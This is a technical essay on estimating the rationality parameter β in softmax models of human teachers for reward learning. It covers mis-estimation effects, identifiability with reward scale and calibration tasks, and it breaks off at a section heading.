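# Can we reliably estimate how rational a human teacher is?

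## The rationality parameter in models of human choice

Reward inference means working out from a person's choices which reward function that person is pursuing. A reward function assigns a number to each thing a machine might do, with higher numbers for better behaviour. Engineers infer reward functions because they often cannot write them down. They can recognise a well-scrambled egg, for example, but would find it hard to define one in terms of a robot's sensors. So they ask a person, the teacher, for evidence about what is good, and fit a reward function to it. This requires a model of how the teacher's choices depend on reward, including how often the teacher picks the worse option. Most methods represent this with one number, the rationality parameter, written β.

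In the user studies of *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020), a teacher watches a robot arm make two swings in a variant of mini-golf and says which she prefers. Each swing is a trajectory, a complete record of the arm's movements from start to finish. She may care about where the ball lands or how smoothly the arm moves, and the robot has to infer this from her answers. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, collected many such answers. Their contractors compared clips of simulated robots and Atari games, each one or two seconds long. They judged several hundred to several thousand pairs per task, at three to five seconds a pair, and anyone making that many quick judgments will make some mistakes.

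*Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) starts from an idealised teacher who prefers option A to option B exactly when A has the higher reward. Each of her answers rules out every reward function that ranks the pair the other way. For simple linear rewards, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) describe this in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* as a cut that removes half of the candidates. If the robot trusts every answer and she presses the wrong button once, it discards the true reward function, and no later answer can restore it. Researchers therefore model a teacher who usually picks the better option, and who does so more often when the difference in reward is large.

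### The softmax rule

The usual model is the softmax rule, also known as the Boltzmann model. Suppose the teacher chooses among n options with rewards r1 to rn. The probability that she picks option i is

P(i) = exp(β·ri) / (exp(β·r1) + … + exp(β·rn))

Each option has a weight, exp(β times its reward), and its probability is its share of the total weight. When β is 0 all the weights equal 1 and the choice is random. As β grows, the weight of the best option swamps the rest, and at infinity the teacher always picks it. For two options, dividing top and bottom by exp(β·rA) gives

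P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(rA − rB)))

so only the difference between the two rewards matters. When A is better than B by one unit of reward, the rule gives these figures:

| β | P(A) | Wrong choices per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 27 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 5 |

If β is 3, each extra unit of reward for A multiplies the odds of choosing A by about 20, so β can't be interpreted without knowing how large a unit of reward is.

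The rule also implies that a teacher errs often when two options are nearly equal and almost never when one is much better. With a β of 3, she picks the worse of two swings 43 times in 100 when they differ by a tenth of a unit, and about once in 400 when they differ by two units. Christiano and his co-authors assumed instead that their contractors had some constant rate of error, even when one option was clearly better. They therefore added a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which means the chance of a wrong answer never drops below 5%.

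Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, calls the softmax rule the default model of stochastic choice in reinforcement learning and derives it from a principle that goes back to the psychologist Duncan Luce in 1959. The principle is that the odds between two options depend only on the gap in their values, not on what other options are available. If better options must also get higher probabilities, softmax is the only rule that works for three or more options. With just two options, any rising curve satisfies the principle, so the argument doesn't single out softmax for the golf teacher, who only ever sees two.

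The principle also fails when options resemble each other. Suppose a robot can pass a rug on the left or on the right, and the teacher likes both routes equally. The softmax rule gives each a probability of one half. If we add a second left-hand route a centimetre from the first, the probability of going left rises to two thirds, although nothing about the teacher has changed. Jeon and co-authors offer a different defence of the softmax rule, which fits the word "rationality" better. They show that a person follows the rule if she settles for a reward that is, on average, within some margin of the best available, and is otherwise as random as possible. The wider the margin, the lower her β.

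### Comparisons, demonstrations and stop signals

People teach robots by making comparisons and in other ways, and researchers call each way a feedback type. Jeon and colleagues showed that one rule can cover many feedback types if the researcher specifies the options the person was choosing from and the trajectory each option stands for.

- In a comparison, the options are the two trajectories on show.
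- In a demonstration, the teacher performs the task herself, and the options are all the trajectories she could have performed.
- With a stop signal, the options are pressing the button and leaving it alone. Pressing stands for the trajectory so far followed by standing still, and leaving it alone stands for whatever the robot was about to do. The press is a comparison in disguise.

These option sets are partly guesswork. Jeon and colleagues concede that researchers may get them wrong because nobody observes them, and other researchers have defined them differently. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) models a demonstration as a series of separate softmax choices, one per action, because nobody can select a whole trajectory in advance in an unpredictable environment. It models a stop signal as a choice among all the moments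 at which the person could have stopped the robot. Pressing the same button is therefore a choice between two options in one paper and among perhaps dozens in the other, so a β fitted under one description may not match a β fitted under the other.

The rule also doesn't require β to be equal across feedback types. Judging two finished golf swings is presumably easier than producing a good one, and Jeon's formula for combining several kinds of evidence has a separate β for each. But Ghosal and colleagues found that, in practice, earlier work often left β out, which amounts to setting it to 1, or chose a single value by hand for all feedback types. They put Christiano's paper in the first group and Jeon's in the second.

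Recent work still usually omits the rationality parameter β or fixes its value in advance. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard reward model for RLHF, the method that trains language models on people's comparisons of the models' answers. Its formula contains a difference in reward but no β. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, report that β is still typically one constant for all annotators and all comparisons. For learning from demonstrations, *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that most current Bayesian methods require the designer to supply the value. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, include β in their comparison formula but set it to infinity for their baseline experiments. That is defensible there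 because their simulated teachers made no errors at that stage, but human teachers do make errors.

Ghosal and his co-authors propose measuring β instead. They give the teacher a calibration task, in which she pursues a reward they already know, and then find the β that makes her choices most probable.

### When people learn the values as they go

Psychologists have been fitting the same parameter for decades under the name inverse temperature, mostly in tasks where participants do not initially know what each option is worth. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, use the example of two slot machines, one that pays out on 20% of plays and another that pays out on 80%. The player has to learn which is which, so a model of the player needs a step for learning as well as one for choosing.

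The learning step keeps a running value, Q, for each machine. After every play the player updates the value of the machine she chose:

Q becomes Q + α(reward − Q)

The term in brackets is the surprise, the gap between what she got and what she expected. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the surprise that she adds to her estimate. She then applies the softmax rule to the Q values. For example, a player with α = 0.3 and β = 3 starts with both values at 0. A payout of 1 raises the value of the machine she played to 0.3, and a second payout raises it to 0.51. She now chooses that machine with probability 0.82. If the next play gives no payout, its value falls to 0.36 and the probability to about 0.74.

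In this setting, a high β can lower the player's earnings. Suppose β is infinite and her first payout comes from the poor machine. Its value is now above 0 while the other's is still 0, so she plays it again. Losses shrink the value towards 0 but never all the way, so she never tries the better machine again. She earns a quarter of what she could, even though the parameter rates her as perfectly rational.

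Work on people who teach robots usually leaves out the teacher's own learning and assumes that she knows what she wants and can see which trajectory has more of it. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that the softmax rule is not itself a model of learning or exploration, and adds an explicit assumption that the person's estimates of reward approach the truth over time. A teacher on her first afternoon with the golf arm is much like the slot-machine player, because she is still finding out what a good swing looks like. Her early answers look noisy when compared with the true reward, even if each one follows from what she believed at the time.

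### What the parameter measures

β measures how consistently choices follow a value function that the researcher has assumed. Anything that loosens the connection lowers it, and several of those things have little to do with irrationality.

Exploration can be mistaken for irrationality. *A new model of decision processing in instrumental learning tasks* notes that researchers often read inverse temperature as the balance between exploiting what one knows and exploring what one does not. A player may sensibly try the worse-looking slot machine to learn about it, but the fit treats her choice as noise. Wilson and Collins describe such choices as "mistakes" or exploring, and the softmax rule does not distinguish between the two.

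Inattention also lowers β. Eckstein, Master and colleagues (2022), in *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context*, gave three learning tasks to 291 people aged 8 to 30. In all three, participants who chose more noisily also showed more signs of poor engagement, such as missed trials and slow responses. In the extreme case, participants press buttons at random, which Wilson and Collins say is not uncommon when nothing is at stake.

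Confusion is harder to isolate, but making a task less clear lowers estimates of rationality, as one would expect. In *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty*, the same participants had a lower estimated β when the experimenters made wins or losses noisier, because the outcomes were harder to read.

The most troubling cause is a wrong model, because it can lower the estimate of β even for a person who does nothing random. In *A Healthy Fear of the Unknown*, Nassar and Gold (2013) simulated players in two tasks where conditions shift without warning. The players learned faster after a large surprise, which is a sensible response to a changing world. When Nassar and Gold fitted a model with a fixed learning rate, the estimated β was lower than the β that had generated the choices, and the gap was larger for more adaptive players. A fully adaptive model also underestimated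 β when fitted to players whose learning rate was fixed. Standard checks did not reveal the problem. The fixed-rate model still beat a model of random choice, and it scored about equally well on a noisy player whom it described correctly and an orderly player whom it did not.

β is therefore a residual that reflects whatever the assumed values fail to explain, including systematic mistakes, so "rationality" is a loose name for it. A golf teacher who wants graceful swings could be entirely consistent and still get a β near 0 if the researcher scores them on distance to the hole.

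If a teacher's choices follow the assumed reward only loosely, the robot should give each one little weight, whether she is bored or experimenting. But the cause of the noise affects how long an estimate of her rationality will stay accurate. Boredom may lift after a break and exploration should fade with practice, while a mismatch between the teacher's goal and the researcher's model will last for as long as the researcher uses that model.

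### Four demands on an estimate

An estimate of β is therefore of use to a robot only if it meets four demands: a fixed unit, recovery, repeatability and transfer.

The unit of utility is a convention, but it has to be set. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) measures utility in multiples of a fixed number of tokens, so β is on the same scale in every game.

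Parameter recovery tests the fitting procedure. The researcher simulates choices from known parameter values, fits the model to those choices, and checks whether the estimates match the original values. Wilson and Collins call success in this test a best case, because the simulated chooser follows the model exactly, which no person does.

Test-retest reliability measures how well estimates from two sessions with the same people agree. It can be low because the measurement is noisy, because people improve with practice, or because they are in a different state in the second session. *Test-retest reliability of behavioral and computational measures of advice taking under volatility* found that measurement noise mattered more than practice in its task, but left much of the variation unexplained.

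The usual measure of such agreement is the intraclass correlation (ICC), which Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019) define in *Intraclass correlation* as the variance between people divided by the total variance. An ICC of 1 means that all the variation comes from stable differences between people, while at 0.5 half of it comes from something else.

*The recoverability, reliability, and generalizability of reward processing parameters* reports two versions of the ICC. One measures consistency, meaning whether people keep their rank order, and the other measures absolute agreement, meaning whether each person's estimate stays the same. If every teacher's β rose by exactly 2 between Monday and Friday, the consistency version would be a perfect 1. Consistency could be enough for a psychologist who wants to know which participants are noisier than others, but a robot needs absolute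 agreement because it puts the value of β itself into the formula.

Transfer means that a β estimated in one task holds in another. Eckstein and colleagues call a parameter generalizable if a person's estimated value stays the same across tasks and models. Reward inference depends heavily on this property because the researcher can fit β most directly in a calibration task, where she knows the reward, but the robot needs it for later teaching, where nobody has specified the reward.

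## When a wrong value changes the inferred reward

In the simplest kind of reward inference, a wrong β doesn't change what the robot does. Suppose one teacher compares golf swings, and the robot infers the maximum-likelihood reward, which is the reward function that makes her answers most probable. The softmax rule contains β and the reward only as a product, so her answers can determine only that product. If the robot assumes a β of 1 when hers is 3, it infers rewards three times too large. Where she gives distance a weight of 2 and smoothness a weight of 1, the robot, given enough answers, infers weights of 6 and 3. The swings keep the same ranking, so the same one is still best. With only a few answers the weights will be off, but two robots that assume different values of β will still infer weights from the same answers that differ only in scale.

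*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes the same equivalence from the teacher's side. Doubling a simulated teacher's temperature (1/β) has the same effect as halving every difference in reward. A teacher who judged a pair correctly 90% of the time would then judge it correctly 75% of the time. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) shows that a wrong β also rescales the inferred reward when a robot learns from demonstrations, provided the robot can consider rewards of that scale.

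This result fails once the robot has a prior or a penalty on the size of rewards, combines several teachers or feedback types, chooses its own questions, or has to decide when it has enough feedback. Some systems meet several of these conditions at once. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a simulated robot arm learns to carry a cup of coffee past a laptop and a person. It limits the overall size of the reward weights, combines demonstrations with comparisons, and picks the comparisons it expects to learn most from.

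### Limits on the size of the reward

Engineers often add a penalty on large reward weights so that the robot doesn't read too much into a few answers. If w stands for the weights and λ for the strength of the penalty, the robot maximises

log-likelihood(βw) − (λ/2)·|w|²

Writing u for the product βw turns this into

log-likelihood(u) − (λ/2β²)·|u|²

The assumed β is now part of the penalty on u, and doubling it cuts that penalty to a quarter. A robot that overestimates β therefore fits the teacher's mistakes too closely, while one that underestimates β keeps u too close to zero. The ranking of the swings can also change, because the penalty shrinks a weight more when there is little evidence for it. The same formula applies to a robot that starts with a bell-shaped prior centred on zero and picks the most probable reward.

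A hard limit on the size of the weights, by contrast, interferes only when β is underestimated by too much. Suppose the limit is 1 and the true weights have a size of 0.5. The robot can compensate for an underestimate of up to a factor of two by scaling up the weights, but it can't fully compensate for a larger one. If β is overestimated, the robot compensates with smaller weights, which always fit under the limit.

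The scale also matters if the robot chooses actions by a softmax rule, because the size of the reward then determines how strongly it favours higher-reward actions. Villin and colleagues bound the resulting loss for small errors in β. The bound grows with the square of the relative error, so it is four times as large when β is 20% off as when it is 10% off, and collecting more demonstrations doesn't remove the loss. The scale matters for language models too when their training weighs the reward against a penalty for drifting from the original model, because halving the reward doubles the penalty's relative weight.

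### Confidence and when to stop asking

Suppose the robot considers only two hypotheses, "A is better by 1" and "B is better by 1", and initially gives them equal probability. The teacher compares the two swings four times, judging independently each time, and picks A three times and B once. Each answer for A multiplies the odds on the first hypothesis by exp(β), and each answer for B divides them by the same factor. A has two more answers than B, so the final odds are exp(2β) to 1.

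| Assumed β | Odds that A is better | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.7 to 1 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 403 to 1 | 0.998 |

Both robots favour A, so they would choose the same swing if they had to choose now, but they differ on whether to keep asking. Suppose each robot stops once it is 95% sure. A robot that assumes a β of 3 stops after one answer. If the teacher's β is really 0.5, that answer is wrong 38% of the time, but the robot is still 95% sure of it. A robot that knew her true β would keep asking until one swing was six answers ahead, which would take about 22 questions on average.

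Underestimating β does much less harm. If her β is 3 and the robot assumes 0.5, it asks about seven questions when one would have been enough. She loses about half a minute, and the robot still gets the right answer.

### Weighing one source against another

Now suppose a careful teacher with a β of 3 picks A once, and a hasty teacher with a β of 1 picks B twice. Under the same hypotheses as before, the careful teacher's answer adds 3 to the log odds that A is better, and each of the hasty teacher's answers subtracts 1. The total is 1, so the probability that A is better is 0.73. A robot that gives both teachers the same β favours B, because B was picked more often. No shared value fixes this, because changing it only changes how strongly the robot favours B. The robot still favours B if the reward difference can take any size.

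The conclusion here depends on the ratio between the two β values. If the robot halves both, A stays ahead by 1.5 to 1. If it halves only the careful teacher's β, B goes ahead by 2 to 1.5. So with two teachers, underestimating one teacher's β can reverse the conclusion, even if the same error would be harmless with that teacher alone.

The same arithmetic applies when one person gives several kinds of feedback. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) infers a single reward function from comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stop signals, using a separate probability formula for each. These formulas contain noise parameters, including a β for comparisons and another for demonstrations, which determine much of the weight each feedback type gets. The paper nevertheless presents it as an advantage that nobody has to choose those weights. Its own tests show that a lot can depend on the noise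 parameters.

In these tests, simulated teachers behaved almost at random, but the robot assumed they were highly reliable. For comparisons, the true β was 0.01 and the robot assumed 5. For demonstrations, the true β was 0.1 and the robot assumed 10. A score of 100 means the robot did as well as one trained on the true reward, and 0 means it did no better than chance.

| What the robot learned from | Cliff grid | Sparse-reward grid |
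|---|---|---|
| All four types, correct β | 100 | 100 |
| All four types, β for comparisons far too high | 90 | 90 |
| All four types, β for demonstrations far too high | 38 | 50 |
| Ratings and stop signals only | 72 | 71 |

The other feedback made up for bad comparisons but not for bad demonstrations, even though the robot had only one demonstration alongside 64 comparisons, 64 ratings and 256 stop signals. It would apparently have done better to ignore the demonstration. But the errors in β were enormous, and with ten runs per condition the two low scores have standard errors of 13 and 17 points. The tests show that other feedback can't be relied on to outweigh a source the robot trusts too much, but they don't show how large the error in β must be before the other feedback fails to do so.

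### Why overestimates usually do more harm

In 2022, Ghosal and colleagues gave a general argument, in three propositions, that overestimating β is worse than underestimating it.

They start with a teacher who never makes a mistake, and claim that the true reward is then a maximum-likelihood estimate whatever β the robot assumes. They argue that her choice has the highest true reward of all the options, and that multiplying every reward by β can't change that. This proof doesn't work because it considers only the numerator of the softmax formula. Suppose a reward function is a pair of numbers, one for each of two options, whose squares must sum to 1. If the true reward is (1, 0), she picks the first option. But (0.71, −0.71) makes that choice more probable, because the gap between the options is wider. A weaker claim does hold for a teacher without errors: the true reward never makes another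 option more probable than the one she picked, and if rewards can take any scale, a scaled-up version of the true reward explains her choices as well as any reward can. So assuming a low β does not turn a perfect teacher's answers into evidence against the true reward.

Their next proposition is that the robot grows more confident as the assumed β rises. The proof compares a β of 0, where the robot learns nothing from the teacher's choice, with an infinite β, where the robot treats her as the idealised teacher whose every answer permanently rules out reward functions. Confidence need not rise steadily between these extremes.

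The last and most important proposition covers a teacher who makes a mistake. If she picks an option that is worse than the best one by some amount d, the probability of that choice under the true reward is at most exp(−βd). This follows from the softmax formula, because dropping every term in the denominator except the one for the best option can only make the fraction larger, and the result is exp(−βd). For an option that is worse by one unit of reward, the upper bound is 0.37 if the robot assumes a β of 1, 0.05 if it assumes 3, and 0.00005 if it assumes 10. At a β of 10, a single accidental choice is nearly enough to make the robot reject the true reward.

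Ghosal and colleagues then tested the argument in simulation, on a 10-by-10 grid of coloured tiles. A reward function gives a value to each of four colours. They fixed the overall size of the four values so the robot couldn't compensate for a wrong β by rescaling them. Simulated teachers followed the softmax rule at various levels of β, and the robot learned from five pieces of feedback. It used either a default β of 1, the true β, or a β fitted in a short calibration task. They measured regret, the amount of true reward the robot lost by acting on the reward it had inferred.

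When teachers were noisy, with a β well below the default, the robot using the default β did much worse than the robots using a fitted β or the true one. The robot with the fitted β did about as well as the one with the true β. When teachers were more reliable than the default implied, using the default reduced performance only slightly. This pattern held for demonstrations, comparisons and stop signals.

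Underestimating β did make the results worse when success was measured by comparing the inferred reward values directly with the true ones. The robot still behaved well on this grid because quite different reward values can lead to the same route. It is less clear whether they would lead to the same route on another grid, and people often infer a reward function precisely because they want to use it somewhere new.

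A 2026 experiment lends some further support to the advice to err low. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* tested four values of β, ranging from random to optimal demonstrators. The robot learned from each kind of demonstrator under each of the four assumed values, with 1, 7 or 15 demonstrations, and the whole experiment ran 30 times. When demonstrations were scarce, the robot did best by assuming that the demonstrator was less rational than she was. Overall, slight underestimates did better than overestimates. The penalty formula above suggests that underestimates help because a lower β gives more weight to the robot's prior over rewards, which is sensible when there are few demonstrations.

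Small errors in β may not matter. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, raising the simulated teachers' temperature from 1 to 1.1 had no effect on the robot's performance, but doubling it lowered performance. The second result probably overstates the harm from a wrong β, because noisier answers contain less information and would also have lowered the performance of a robot that knew the true value.

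### Choosing what to ask

A robot that chooses its own questions uses β both to interpret answers and to predict how much it would learn from each question. A low value can do serious harm when the robot uses it to choose questions.

Suppose the robot can ask about one of two pairs of swings. In the close pair, the swings differ by half a unit of reward, and the robot assigns each a 50% chance of being better. In the lopsided pair, they differ by two units, but the robot already assigns one a 90% chance of being better. The table gives the expected information from asking about each pair, in bits. One bit is what the robot would learn from a perfectly reliable answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

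| Assumed β | Close pair | Lopsided pair |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.19 |

If the teacher's β is 10, the robot should ask about the close pair. A robot that assumes a β of 1 expects her to guess on that pair, so it asks about the lopsided pair and learns half as much. Merker and colleagues use this kind of calculation, with an assumed β, to choose comparisons for their coffee-carrying robot arm.

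A wrong estimate of the teacher's rationality matters more when the robot also chooses the type of feedback. Ghosal and colleagues found that the best type depends on how rational the teacher is, even when she is equally rational in all of them. Demonstrations were the most informative for a highly rational teacher and comparisons for a very noisy one. In a demonstration, the teacher chooses among everything she could do, and a noisy teacher will often do something that reveals little about what she wants. In a comparison, the robot can limit her choice to two revealing options.

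To separate the two uses of β, one experiment gave robots either the correct or the default value for choosing questions, and either the correct or the default value for interpreting the answers. The simulated teacher was poor at demonstrations (a β of 0.1), better at stop signals (1) and excellent at comparisons (10). The default was 1 for all three. In this setting, using the correct values to choose questions was particularly important. Using the default to interpret comparisons did less damage, because it only underestimated how rational the teacher was when making them.

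The result changed when the default β was too high for every feedback type. The default robot assumed a β of 10, but the true values were 1 for demonstrations, 0.5 for comparisons and 0.1 for stop signals. It still asked mostly for demonstrations, which were the teacher's strongest type of feedback. But it treated them as far more reliable than they were, so correcting the β it used for interpretation now mattered more.

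Ghosal and his co-authors recommend erring toward a low β when no accurate estimate is available. This is sound advice for a robot that takes whatever feedback one teacher gives, but incomplete for a robot that chooses what to ask. In their first experiment, the default β was ten times too low for comparisons and ten times too high for demonstrations, so the robot treated the teacher's best and worst types of feedback as equally reliable. Lowering every value wouldn't be safe either, because a robot that assumes everyone is noisy will tend to ask for comparisons, even from people who give excellent demonstrations. The robot could instead use a cautiously low β to interpret answers and its best estimate of β to choose questions, although their experiments did not test this combination.

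### How sensitive inference is to small errors

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, investigated whether tiny errors in the model of the teacher can ruin the inferred reward. They considered errors of any kind, not just a wrong β, and measured them by the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. They measured the error in the inferred reward by the squared distance between the inferred and the true parameters.

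The paper's first theorem shows that, in any task with continuous actions, an arbitrarily small error in the robot's model of a person can badly distort the reward it infers. For any error greater than zero, some possible person differs from the model by less than that error, yet leads the robot to infer a reward whose squared error is more than half the largest the task allows. The proof constructs a person who behaves exactly as the model predicts, except that under the true reward she strongly prefers the precise actions that happen to be in the robot's data. This preference covers such narrow ranges of actions that her overall behaviour barely changes. In the paper's example, actions and rewards both run from 0 to 1, and a person whose true reward parameter is near 0 has an inexplicable preference for actions very close to 1. The robot sees her choose 1 and concludes that her parameter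 is near 1.

It is hard to imagine a real teacher like this. A wrong β doesn't produce one either, because changing β makes all the good options slightly more or less probable together, with no spikes at particular actions.

Their second theorem is more encouraging. It bounds the expected error in the inferred reward by a constant times the error in the model, so a slightly wrong model gives a slightly wrong reward. The bound requires a condition called strong log-concavity, which means roughly that any observed action makes one value of the reward parameter most likely, and values further from it on either side less likely. This condition can fail in very simple tasks. In their example on a 3-by-3 grid, moving up is the best action when the parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between, so seeing someone move up supports two separate ranges of values.

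Hong and colleagues checked the encouraging result on grids and on Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. In one test, they collected flights from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways, and trained a program to imitate them. They then moved the robot's model of the player step by step from a near-perfect pilot towards this imitation. The inferred position of the landing pad became more accurate as the model improved, with no sign that a small error in the model caused a large error in the inferred position.

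Large errors can badly damage inference. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found such damage when they applied the softmax rule to simulated people with a systematic bias. A robot that knew the type of bias but had the wrong value for its strength often did much better than one using the softmax rule.

None of Hong's experiments varied β, and if they had, their measure of error would have been a poor guide to whether a robot chooses well. The golf robot from the start of this section assumed a β of 1 instead of 3 and inferred weights of 6 and 3 instead of 2 and 1. Its squared error is 20, four times the squared size of the true weights, but it still picks the right swing.

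## Separating the teacher's consistency from the size of the reward

The golf robot could tolerate a wrong β because it had one teacher and one kind of feedback. A robot that combines several sources needs a better estimate of β itself, and choices alone don't provide enough information for that.

As with the golf robot, choices reveal only the product of β and the reward. Dividing β by any positive number k and multiplying every reward by k leaves the weight of each option unchanged:

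exp((β/k)·(k·ri)) = exp(β·ri)

The two descriptions of the teacher therefore make any record of her choices equally likely, so collecting more answers can't distinguish them. Asking about pairs with larger differences in reward doesn't help either, because k scales every difference by the same factor.

One teacher might have a β of 4 and think swing A is better by half a unit. Another might have a β of 0.5 and think it is better by four units. Both pick A 88% of the time. We can't tell the careful teacher with little at stake from the careless one with a lot at stake, however many golf swings they compare. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) describes the same problem for people playing competitive games.

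Pitis points out that no derivation of the softmax rule from axioms determines β. He argues that any claim about the "right" temperature is meaningless until someone fixes the reward scale. He also notes that engineers doing RLHF often tune both the size of the learned reward and the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model. Only the ratio of the two matters, so they could tune the ratio alone.

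Long demonstrations do not by themselves separate β from the reward scale. Models of demonstrations often add a bonus for states in which the person's later choices remain varied. In Pitis's equations this bonus is divided by β, so it grows with the reward and k still cancels. In Ghosal and colleagues' formula for demonstrations, the bonus has a fixed size. A robot using that formula could in principle separate β from the reward scale, but only because the modeller fixed the size of the bonus in advance. The unit of reward therefore has to come from an assumption, because the choices alone do not supply it.

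### Fixing the length of the reward

The easiest solution is to fix the size of the reward. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the researcher can require the squares of the weights to add up to 1.

Virk and colleagues separate consistency (β) from reward size in two-player games where one player's gain is the other's loss and both players follow the softmax rule. They first estimate the product of β and the reward weights from the logarithms of the ratios between how often each player chooses each action. They then divide the length of that product by the assumed length of the weights to get β. This works only if the features vary enough to determine the proportions of the weights and the players don't choose uniformly at random, since uniform play provides no information about the weights.

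The experiment compared the method with an older one that must be given β, using simulated games with ten actions per player and 10,000 observed plays. The true β was 0.5, and the true weight vector had a length of 1.

| What the method was told | Average error in the weights |
|---|---|
| The length of the weights | 0.12 |
| β = 0.5 (correct) | 0.14 |
| β = 1 | 0.50 |
| β = 0.25 | 1.04 |

Nearly all of the error in the last two rows is in the scale of the weights, which often doesn't matter. The errors of 0.5 and 1 are what one would get by inferring the weights in the right proportions but at half and at twice their true size. Virk and colleagues nevertheless take these rows as proof that their method is necessary. Their method is also "blind" only to β. They gave it the length of the weights instead, which nobody knows for a real person.

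Their analysis shows that if the assumed length is twice the true length, the estimated β is half the true one, but the proportions of the weights are unaffected. In a simulation with assumed lengths from a tenth of the true length to ten times it, the error in the proportions stayed low.

For a single teacher, fixing the length of the weights is a harmless convention, but the resulting β is hard to interpret. For example, the golf teacher with a β of 3 gives distance a weight of 2 and smoothness a weight of 1. Rescaling her weights to a length of 1 changes her β to 6.7. If the researcher had measured distance in half-metres instead of metres, her weights would have been 1 and 1, and rescaling would have given a β of 4.2. Her answers are the same in both cases, but her measured rationality is more than a third lower because the unit of distance changed.

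The convention becomes a real assumption when the researcher compares people, because giving every teacher's reward the same length assumes that they all care equally. Someone who is nearly indifferent between golf swings will then look irrational.

### Using teachers who share a reward

If several teachers pursue the same reward, the robot can learn the ratios of their β values without knowing the reward. Suppose one teacher picks swing A over swing B 95% of the time and another does so 73% of the time. The logarithms of their odds are about 3 and 1. Each logarithm equals the teacher's β times the difference in reward between the swings. That difference is the same for both teachers, so the first β is about three times the second. The values themselves could be 3 and 1 or 30 and 10, depending on the size of the difference.

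To weigh one teacher's answers against another's, it is enough to know the ratio of their consistencies. The same method works for one person who gives several types of feedback, provided she has the same reward in mind throughout. A robot could use it to learn, without a calibration task, that her comparisons are ten times as reliable as her demonstrations. The method's weakness is that it assumes the reward is the same. If the first teacher merely cares three times as much about golf as the second, the data look exactly as they would if she were three times as consistent.

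In *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, Liu, Lu and Sun (2025) apply this idea to people who compare language models' answers. They assume that everyone shares one reward function and let β depend on facts about the person or the situation, such as age or expertise. To fix the unit, they build β from a known term plus terms that the algorithm learns.

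A simple version would be

β = 1 + γ × (years of experience)

with only γ to be learned. A novice has a β of 1 by definition. If γ comes out at 0.2, someone with ten years' experience has a β of 3, or three times a novice's. Without the fixed 1, one could double everybody's β, halve the reward and predict the same answers. The known term therefore works like a reference group, against which the model measures everyone else.

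The known term makes β and the reward distinguishable only if no combination of the learned terms can reproduce it. Liu and colleagues say it just has to be nonzero somewhere, which isn't quite enough. If the formula also contained a constant for the algorithm to learn, that constant could absorb any change to the fixed 1, and the ambiguity would return.

Fixing the novice's β at 1 also determines the signs of the rewards and of everyone else's β. Their model allows β to be negative for people who tend to prefer the worse answer, so without this anchor, flipping the sign of every β and every reward would leave the predictions unchanged. Experts would then be indistinguishable from people who tend to prefer the worse answer under the opposite rewards. The anchor rules this out by assuming that novices tend to prefer better answers.

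### Leaving it to a prior

A Bayesian can't avoid such conventions by putting a prior on both β and the reward and learning them from data, because the data only determine their product. Suppose a robot considers values of 1 and 3 for both β and the gap between the swings, and thinks all four combinations are equally likely. The teacher's answers eventually reveal that the product is 3, so either β is 1 and the gap is 3, or β is 3 and the gap is 1. Each possibility has a probability of one half, and more answers won't change that.

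If the prior had favoured one of the two combinations by four to one, the robot would have ended up favouring it by four to one. The robot's final beliefs about β could then look like a measurement even though they partly reflect the designer's prior.

This matters for a suggestion by Ghosal and colleagues, who mention that one could fit β to choices made under an unknown reward by averaging over all the rewards the person might have. This would work in their grid world, but only because they fixed the size of the reward, which sets the scale for β.

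### Calibrating with a known reward

Their main proposal, the calibration task, has four steps:

1. The researcher chooses a reward function and shows it to the teacher.
2. The teacher gives feedback as if that reward were her own, for example by saying which of two routes is better.
3. For each choice, the researcher lists the options she had and works out what each was worth under the known reward.
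4. The researcher finds the β that makes all her choices together most probable.

For a comparison or a stop signal, the last step means maximising the sum, over all her choices, of

β·r(chosen) − log(exp(β·r1) + … + exp(β·rn))

The first term favours a high β when the teacher picked something good, and the second penalises a high β when better options were available. Setting the slope to zero shows that the fitted β is the one at which a softmax chooser, facing the same options, would on average get the same reward as she did.

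We can calculate a teacher's β by hand when she chooses between two options whose rewards always differ by one unit. If she picks the better option eight times out of ten, her β is the natural logarithm of 8/2, or about 1.4. If the researcher had written the same rewards in numbers ten times as large and she had made the same choices, her β would have been about 0.14. The calibrated β therefore depends on the reward scale the researcher showed her.

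In their simulations, Ghosal and co-authors calibrated β using four randomly chosen rewards, with five pieces of feedback under each. They then kept the fitted β fixed while the robot inferred a new reward from five further pieces. They say they chose a simple procedure over a practical one because they wanted to find out whether a good β matters.

### The test with seven people

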